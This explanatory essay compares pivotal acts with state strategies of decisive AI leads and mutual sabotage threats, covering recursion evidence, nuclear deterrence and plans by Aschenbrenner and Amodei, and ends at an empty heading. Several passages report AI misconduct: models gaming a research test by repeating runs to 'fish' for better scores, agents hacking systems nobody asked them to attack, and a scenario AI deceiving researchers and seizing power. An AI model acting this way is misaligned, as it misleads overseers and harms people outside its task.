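# Decisive AI leads and mutual sabotage threats between states, compared with the pivotal act

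## What is a pivotal act, and why apply the idea to states?

In writing about AI risk, a pivotal act is a single action, usually by one actor with powerful AI, that removes the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI. The idea comes from researchers who study how to keep very capable AI under human control. For years they discussed it mostly as a problem for whichever laboratory built such AI first. Since 2024, national-security writers have proposed two similar strategies for states. One calls on a state, in practice the United States, to win a lead so large that no rival can resist. In the other, states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. The best-known version of this second strategy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first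 strike.

### The acute risk period

A pivotal act would end what writers on AI risk call the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, used the phrase when it explained its strategy to donors (MIRI 2017). It argued that people need a stable stretch of time to work out what a good long-run future looks like, and that the acute risk period has to end first because they cannot have that stability while the threat of catastrophe forces every big decision. MIRI expected that ending the period would take some new technology, most likely one that AI helped to develop.

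Some writers use the phrase more broadly. The wiki entry *Acute Risk Period*, on the forum LessWrong, covers every means of destroying civilization, including nuclear war. The narrower sense is more useful for judging the two state strategies because both respond to AI.

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gave the standard explanation in *AGI Ruin* for why the period would last even if the leading developers were careful: their care would not protect the world from systems built by others. He argued that because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, each year a weaker actor with a smaller share of the world's computing power can build what only the leader could build before. His illustrative figure was that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

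Yudkowsky argued that two obvious responses would not remove the danger. The leader could build only weak, harmless systems, but that would not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. All the large developers could agree to hold back, but he thought this would only delay the danger. Unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere, smaller and smaller actors would become able to build dangerous systems.

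People dispute the argument's premises. If defenders with good AI could contain a bad one, a single careless project would cause an accident that people could recover from. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list this among the points on which readers may disagree with them. Both work at MIRI, and they assume that defensive technology will often fall short, above all against biological weapons. They also assume that making advanced AI do what its builders intend is a hard technical problem. Someone who thinks it is easy has less reason to fear a careless developer.

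### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The fullest definition of a pivotal act is in *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend). The term covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon is meant to keep the term narrow, because Yudkowsky worried that researchers would stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. Someone studying driverless trucks could argue that unemployed truckers slow the economy, which makes countries hostile, which leads to arms races in AI. Each link may be true, but the work still changes nothing important about who builds what. Raemon also complained about loose usage in a 2022 forum post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*.

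Arbital illustrates the definition with a deck of cards. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, meaning AIs vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster, and dealing continues until an ace turns up. A joker that kept every ace from appearing would be pivotal. So would a card that changed the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red, even though the game would continue. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, though it would be welcome. Arbital also lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as not pivotal.

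In one of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act, a developer has an AI that can safely do one limited engineering job, and uses it to scan the brains of fifty human researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar month, those researchers would have more than eight hundred years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but working that much faster than everyone else would improve their odds enough for the act to count as pivotal.

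In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world, and this is the sense that carries over to states. His stock example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the processors used for AI development everywhere. He did not advocate doing this, but used it as a rough, slightly high estimate of how much power a pivotal act requires. The example also supports the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. The other developers do not want to stop and are about as strong as you are, so anything able to stop them all must be powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

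Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, agreed in 2022 that the world needs a large change of course but objected to one actor bringing it about. Critch called the alternative a pivotal process, in which many actors reach the same result through many steps, with no single decisive move. The example was an "immune system" for the internet, with much better computer security everywhere and a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any machines running an AI that had escaped control. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

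Critch's case against the single act was largely about the harm done before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that plans to shut down its competitors by force frightens them into hurrying and taking more risks. It also has to recruit people who are willing to break into other firms and ignore national borders, which makes it a bad place to work and an even greater problem for everyone else. Critch thought the danger from careless developers shows that the world must stop dangerous projects, but not that the first laboratory to succeed must do the stopping. That laboratory could instead demonstrate its abilities to influential outsiders and help them regulate.

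Yudkowsky objected that somebody would have to run the pulse devices, watch every computer on Earth and decide what to do about countries that refused, and that a plan can sound gentle simply because it leaves these details out. Other defenders of the pivotal act argued that each extra participant adds another way for the plan to fail, and that delay hurts careful projects most. These objections are fair, but Critch claimed only that trying to coordinate is safer than having one laboratory act alone, not that humanity would succeed.

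Critch did not object to humanity having the means to shut down a runaway AI, or one that an irresponsible country was building unsafely. He objected to AI developers holding that power. If laboratories shouldn't hold it, governments are the obvious candidates, because they already have spies, hackers, missiles and control over chip exports. MIRI has also turned to governments, and since 2023 it has worked for an international agreement among the major ones to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. But states fear one another at least as much as they fear AI, which the argument about laboratories mostly left out.

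### A lead that no one can challenge

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if one project got far enough ahead of all the others to gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage. A reader's comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Barnett and Scher define it similarly and name the US government as one possible holder.

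The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the dominant power might need to be safe from every existing or future attack. The American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 is a good test. One member of Grace's reading group thought that the United States could have won control of the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle that question, but a weapon that ruins a rival's cities might still leave the rival fighting.

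A state with such an advantage might also decline to use it, which is why definitions describe what the holder *could* do. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarizes Bostrom's view that people are wary of betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that many of the restraints on human leaders would not apply to an artificial system.

A decisive strategic advantage differs from a pivotal act in being a position rather than an action. A state could have complete superiority and still leave every foreign AI project running, in which case the acute risk period would continue. Conversely, the fifty fast researchers might greatly change the odds without making anyone a ruler. A state that uses its superiority to shut down or control all the other projects has a decisive strategic advantage and also performs a pivotal act.

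### Deterrence, prevention and preemption

Deterrence means discouraging someone from acting by making them expect a bad result. Deterrence by denial makes them expect the attempt to fail, as a thick vault door does for bank robbers. Deterrence by punishment makes them expect the penalty to outweigh the gain even if the attempt succeeds, as a long prison sentence does.

MAD relied on punishment, since neither superpower could stop the other's missiles but each could launch its own in return. The American Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War plan to shoot down incoming missiles, was an attempt at denial, and it never produced a reliable shield. Either kind of threat fails if the state making it lacks the ability to carry it out, but punishment can also fail because the other side doubts that the state would go through with it, since doing so usually invites retaliation. A threat to wreck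 an AI project is mainly denial, because a wrecked project produces no AI, while a threat to hit something else the rival values is punishment.

Scholars of war also distinguish two reasons for striking first. A government launches a preemptive attack because it believes fighting will start within days or hours whatever it does. It launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Since a government considering a preventive attack faces no imminent threat, it has time to negotiate, catch up or wait, and its fears about the future may be wrong. Preventive attacks are therefore judged much more harshly in law and moral opinion.

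The historical cases that AI strategists cite are mostly preventive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to halt the Soviet Union's rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper's wording is inconsistent. Its abstract describes rivals responding with "preventive sabotage", while a later passage calls a government superintelligence project in the American desert "vulnerable to preemptive attack".

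Bombing a half-built data center is preventive by the usual definitions, because no attack is imminent. The label gets harder to apply as a project nears completion. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks the system is a week from completion, will see the last stage of training much as a general sees an enemy fueling its missiles. The bombing will look unprovoked to anyone who thinks the system is five years away or doubts that it will work.

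### Two strategies for states

Under the decisive-lead strategy, a government would gather talent, money and compute (the chips and data centers on which AI runs), reach superintelligence before anyone else, and use it to set terms for the rest of the world. Barnett and Scher call this the US National Project. Supporters say that a race is coming anyway and that a democracy should win it. The idea gained official standing in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

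Under the mutual sabotage strategy, called MAIM, a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect rivals to disable its project, through anything from covert interference to strikes on data centers, and so has reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Barnett and Scher, who treat it as a scenario called Threat of Sabotage, are less sure that it would be stable. They rate the risk of war as high under both strategies.

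Three questions help compare a decisive AI lead or a mutual sabotage threat with a pivotal act. The first is who acts, because Yudkowsky's single actor and Critch's many actors face different problems. The second is whether the danger ends, since a state can beat its rival, or frighten it into slowing down, and still leave somebody able to build a catastrophic AI a few years later. The third is what rivals do in the meantime. The laboratory in Yudkowsky's example burns the chips before anyone can respond, but a national project takes years to build, and other governments will be watching it.

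## Could an AI lead give one state decisive power over the rest?

The decisive-lead strategy depends on a series of steps, each leading to the next. A state gets ahead in AI models, then sets its best models to do AI research on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. Research speeds up so much that rivals fall years behind. The state uses its better AI to build new weapons or a far larger economy, and gains power that nobody else can resist. Any step could fail even if the earlier ones succeeded, and the evidence from 2026 supports some steps much better than others.

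The chain also assumes that the state keeps control of its AI, since without control it would not gain power over anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues write that with today's safeguards, losing control during a full-speed recursion is "highly likely and the default".

### How far ahead the leader is

American companies lead Chinese ones by a matter of months. Most public measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries.

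*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the index Raschka used, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released it on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

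Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private figure is probably fairer, since developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose.

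These figures leave out private models. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models, and Chinese laboratories may be holding some back too. Still, nothing in the public record points to a lead of several years. A lead of a few months can become decisive only if something multiplies it.

### Whether AI can do the research alone

The recursion, in which AI does AI research, is supposed to multiply research effort. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a single AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. Running 10,000 copies of it would be equivalent to a million researchers working around the clock. They claim that even a tenfold overall speedup, much less than that number suggests, would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

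*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, tested how close models are to doing such research. Owen and Bye asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. After a correction for how slowly its method ran, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

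Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that lucky variation would raise the score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone relying on such models has to check every result, which would slow recursive self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that already knew the human method, scored highest by rebuilding part of it but still fell short of the original paper, which suggests that models struggle to carry out good ideas as well as to have them.

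This evidence counts against the view that a state could already start the recursion, the second link in the chain. But Owen and Bye tested only one technique, and they stress that models have improved a great deal within a year.

AI models that fail at tasks on their own can still help people work faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes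 other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

People drew different conclusions from that estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that METR had seen no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. The British government's AI Security Institute was more cautious in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, which said that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. A doubling while people direct the work is a large effect, but it is far from recursive self-improvement,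 and nobody has shown that one leads smoothly to the other.

### How much a head start is worth

Suppose a recursion does work, and the leader starts one when its closest rival is six months behind. From that day, the leader's research runs ten times as fast, so in the next six months it does what would have taken five years at the old pace. The rival, still working at the old pace, has by then only reached the point where the leader started. The leader is now five years of research ahead, which is its head start multiplied by the speedup.

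The table shows how far that five-year lead shrinks under less favorable assumptions. Every row starts with the rival six months behind.

| What happens | Leader's research lead after six months, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Tenfold speedup, rival keeps to the old pace | 5 years |
| Twofold speedup, rival keeps to the old pace | 1 year |
| Tenfold speedup, rival already works at twice the old pace and then starts its own tenfold recursion | 2.5 years |
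| Tenfold speedup, but a fifth of the work cannot go any faster | 21 months |
| Tenfold speedup, rival steals the leader's model after three months and then works at five times the old pace | 15 months |

Among the rows with a tenfold speedup, theft shrinks the lead the most. After three months, the leader's model reflects two and a half years of research, and a rival that copies it gains all of that at once, along with the automated researchers. The theft row is based on the assumption that the thief has fewer chips, so its automated researchers work at half the leader's speed. A thief with as many chips as the leader would catch up immediately.

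Slow physical work limits how much AI can speed up research. If a fifth of a research program's time goes to building chip factories or waiting for test flights, and that part gets no faster, then making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole program by only 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10), or about 3.6 times. Even if the rest took no time at all, the program would be only five times faster.

A rival that starts its own recursion six months late and matches the leader's speed stays five years behind in research but reaches each milestone only six months after the leader. If both states invent the same weapon and take three years to build it, the leader has it alone for six months.

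The tenfold figure is an assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, examines what could sustain or stop such an acceleration. It starts from models that economists have adapted to AI, which describe progress with the equation dA/dt = k × A^r. Here A is the efficiency with which AI uses its chips, k is a constant, and r equals 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much a larger research workforce helps, and is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, and progress speeds up until, in the model, it becomes infinite on a particular date.

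Because of the same λ, a million AI researchers might bring only a tenfold speedup. If a laboratory started with 1,000 people, a million would be a thousand times as many. With λ at one third, the pace would rise by a factor of the cube root of a thousand, which is ten.

Ord objects that these models treat the feedback as continuous, when each round of improvement takes time. An AI might improve the software wrapped around it in seconds, but developing a better way of training the next model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Progress can become infinite only if the rounds shrink toward zero fast enough. For example, if the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years.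 If rounds have a minimum length, growth may be extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite, however much each round adds.

Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. He describes an explosion in which progress starts at the ordinary human rate, accelerates as machines take over the research, continues for a while at a steady machine rate, and then levels off. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) collects arguments from critics of fast takeoff, who suggest that limits such as shortages of compute, the pace of physical work and gaps in knowledge could end the acceleration early.

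During the acceleration phase, the leader pulls further ahead of a rival a few months behind. Ord lists this among the dangers of recursion because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Once the leader levels off, a rival on the same path catches up in about as many months as the original head start, provided both reach the same ceiling. Ord argues that a recursion could also stall early because of flaws in the AI that began it, so a rival with a better starting design might finish higher.

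Hendrycks and colleagues think a first mover's advantage could last for years or indefinitely. For that, the leader would have to turn its temporary research lead into an advantage its rival could not undo by catching up.

### New weapons and a larger economy

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, which they call "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from attacking them outright. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, unusual devices that produce electromagnetic pulses, and next-generation drones.

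The higher level is a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader also neutralizes its rivals' nuclear deterrents. AI might make the ocean "transparent" by detecting submarines that now rely on being hidden. It might locate every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defense that could stop whatever an enemy managed to fire. It might also deceive rivals so elaborately that they no longer knew what was happening. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs, because such a state could speed up every kind of military research at once.

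A state might also gain power through its economy. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn money into labor by buying chips and running more agents. National power would then depend on the quality of the models and the number of chips to run them, so a modest lead in models would matter less against a rival with far more chips. Turning economic growth into ships, aircraft and factories also takes years, which gives rivals time to respond.

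Of these possibilities, the cyberweapon has the most evidence behind it. In April 2026 a model completed, for the first time, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the British AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both of these OpenAI models had broken into a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They did so in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute.

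The result concerns the step from better models to new weapons. It shows that a short lead can matter a great deal, because models went from always failing to always succeeding in one generation. But it falls well short of subnuclear dominance. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Disabling one company's network is also much easier than disabling a whole country's power, water and communications while its engineers work to restore them.

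Rivals a few months behind the leader can also carry out cyberattacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The better hacking tools that come with a lead also make it easier to steal the leader's model and erase that lead.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

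Decisive power over a nuclear-armed rival requires a strategic monopoly, which the political scientist James Fearon argues AI is unlikely to provide. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people can. He thinks AGI will not make possible a "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons before they can launch, or a perfect defense against the ones that do launch.

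Fearon's main reasons are that destroying another country's entire nuclear force is enormously complex and that nobody can test a plan for it in the real world. The defender can also respond in many ways, such as building decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its command computers from outside networks, and adding other means of delivering warheads. Even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could therefore not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal.

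Destroying all of a state's nuclear launchers in one strike would require near-perfect reliability. Suppose the defender has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, and on average two survive. At 99.9 percent per launcher, the chance of complete success rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of nuclear retaliation. A missile shield might stop the last few warheads, but it too would have to work the first time. Without a rehearsal, the attacker would not know whether its real chance per launcher was 99.9 percent or 90 percent.

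Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence would be far more capable than the AGI Fearon had in mind. Their list of possible superweapons ends with "unknown unknowns", breakthroughs nobody can foresee today, and it is hard to prove that a much greater intelligence would not find one. A superintelligence might also simulate an attack so accurately that it needed fewer real tests. The disagreement is about how far intelligence can replace experience of the real world. Fearon has the better case. The obstacles he describes are mostly facts about submarines, launchers and the people operating them, and a defender can easily change some of those facts at the last minute. A rival six months behind would also have strong AI to help it hide its weapons.

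Only states with large, well-hidden arsenals have this protection in full. A country with a few missiles in known places has much less, and a country with no nuclear weapons has none. Subnuclear dominance might let the leader control most of the world's governments. But the leader couldn't push China, Russia or the United States past the point where they could credibly threaten nuclear war, so it would lack a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

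Fearon expects the main threat from AGI to be that it helps individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or undermine societies through mass subversion. A lead over rival governments would not by itself remove that danger.

Leaders may also misjudge how close anyone is to a strategic monopoly. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. An American project to find all of China's submarines could provoke an attack if leaders in Beijing expected it to succeed, even if it was bound to fail.

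## What do the plans for a national AI lead propose?

Writers who want a national AI lead mostly agree on how to get one: build data centers quickly, guard the best models against theft, and keep advanced chips away from China. They disagree about what a state should do once it is ahead. Some would use part of the lead for safety work, some would offer rivals a bargain, and some have proposed nothing beyond staying ahead.

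### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected that by about 2028 the US government would take charge of developing AGI, with the leading laboratories and cloud companies working for it under much tighter security. He thought private companies could not keep their models from Chinese spies.

He argued for a lead largely out of fear of the alternative. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes him as saying that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race. He also feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship last indefinitely.

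Aschenbrenner proposed two uses for the lead. The first is to make AI development safer. A state well ahead could use some of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI is doing AI research, and put extra work into alignment. A state only two months ahead could not stop for six months. The second is to bargain with China. Once China could see that it was going to lose, Washington would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its internal affairs. In return, China would accept international rules on building superintelligence.

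Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it unclear how such a plan would work. China would have to hold off from attacking while the United States pulled ahead. China would then have to give in to pressure, or the United States would have to disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety regime once nobody could force it to accept one.

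On the first problem, Aschenbrenner argues that the offer itself should prevent a last desperate attack, since a government facing defeat would prefer a deal that leaves it in power. But Beijing would have to believe the promise, and a state about to become unchallengeable has no obvious way to guarantee that it will keep its word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when the leading state cannot credibly commit not to use AGI for domination.

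### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest defense priority for their supplies. It did not recommend any particular use for AGI once the government had it.

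Later official statements have the same gap. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a race for GDP. They count a state as racing only if it seeks a decisive strategic advantage. By that test, much of the official language is imprecise, because American companies could outsell Chinese ones for decades without either country having won.

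The first Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for settling the terms later. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their weapons until inspections were working, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner's bargain could fail for the same reason. His best reply is that a rival facing superintelligence would have less hope of catching up than Stalin had.

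### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described how the coalition would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips.

The coalition would then use its military superiority as a threat and share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Amodei also hoped AI would defeat censorship and so help autocracies become democratic. That goes well beyond Aschenbrenner's bargain, which would leave the Chinese government alone at home, and it gives Beijing more to fear from losing.

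Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes what he expects if an authoritarian government wins the AI race. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. With AI they would need fewer people. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and software could read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democratic governments come second on his list, which also includes AI companies.

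Amodei is not reassured by nuclear weapons. He doubts that submarines would stay hidden, and he suggests that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. The obstacles to a disarming strike that James Fearon described, such as decoys and hidden launchers, would not prevent this. Amodei grants that such a takeover may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. He would not be satisfied with a balance of power either, since each bloc could still use its AI to repress its own people.

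He says a coalition with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. It could also be more careful, because if export controls held autocracies back for a few years, democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more slowly. In January he thought that slowing down more than slightly was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down more deliberately. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He still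 rejects a pause. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, thinks the coalition plan is bad for American security whatever one's view of China. Tegmark (2024) argued in *The Hopium Wars* that if the United States and China race to build AGI, "the only winners will be machines". He would instead build tool AI, meaning systems for particular jobs that people can keep under control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports export controls but objects to the tone, and in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he doubts that treating the situation as aggressively adversarial leads to good outcomes.

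Amodei answers Tegmark by arguing that careful builders can make the risk of losing control very small. If he is right, it matters a great deal who wins, and a democratic lead is worth having, but otherwise it hardly matters which country builds the system that escapes. Much of the argument over a national lead depends on this disagreement about alignment.

### The scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a story about how an AI race might go. An American company builds AI that can do AI research, and a Chinese rival that has stolen one of its models follows only months behind. Researchers then find signs that the company's newest AI is deceiving them, and a small committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

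The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the suspect AI system because it fears China, and the AI eventually takes over and kills humanity. In the other, the committee stops using the system, and the government pools other companies' chips to protect the lead while researchers build an AI whose reasoning they can follow. The United States prevails, and the committee has enormous power.

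In the second ending, Aschenbrenner's idea works. The leader spends its margin on safety and still wins. The events are invented, so they are not evidence that this would happen, but they show how much depends on a single decision by a few frightened people with unclear evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing one.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, that the United States should instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it can without losing. In the meantime, it should try to slow China down. Under this plan, the American lead would make it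 safe to stop and talk.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage or attack its data centers, which would be impossible to hide.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would act. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes much more likely if a rival can see that an intelligence explosion has begun. If so, a national project is safe until it makes much progress, and the risk of attack is greatest just as its lead becomes useful.

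Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman generalize this problem in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that a state has reason to race if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments are rational and understand this, but that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A rival that understands the stakes has reason to attack before it loses. Each side has reason to cut corners on safety, which raises the risk that someone loses control of the AI. Whoever runs the winning project may also gain enough power to overwhelm the democracy that paid for it.

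A supporter of racing can avoid this problem by giving up one of the assumptions, but that also weakens the case for racing. If Beijing does not understand the stakes, it is unlikely to start a war over AI, but it is also unlikely to be racing hard, so the United States can go slower. If superintelligence would not bring decisive power, there is less reason to fight over it, but also less to gain from building it first. The supporter could instead accept all three dangers and argue that losing to a dictatorship would be worse. That position is coherent, but it depends on how one weighs a high chance of tyranny against some chance of extinction.

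Amodei partly answers the worry about democracy at home. He would ban governments from using AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens or for mass propaganda, and he wants to prevent a handful of people from being able to operate a drone army alone. The executive branch would hold the AI, so he suggests that other branches may need to oversee it directly. Those protections would have to be in place before the lead became decisive, because afterward the people they restrain could ignore them.

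Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing even while granting, at first, most of what its supporters believe. They list five ways that AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- misaligned AI seizes power;
- a person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world;
- a state starts a preventive war;
- a series of AI shocks brings down one social system after another;
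- people gradually hand over control until they cannot get it back.

The five depend on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Even small risks add up. For illustration, if each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. They claim that a race raises these risks for the winner as well as the loser, because racing means giving up some safety for speed.

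Supporters of speed have a good argument that slowing AI would also slow safety research. Researchers cannot easily learn to control very capable systems by studying weak ones, and capable systems may do much of the research. Amodei made a similar argument about the calls for a pause in 2023, when he saw little use for extra time because models were so limited. He thinks current models are worth studying closely, so his argument now favors slowing down.

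### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

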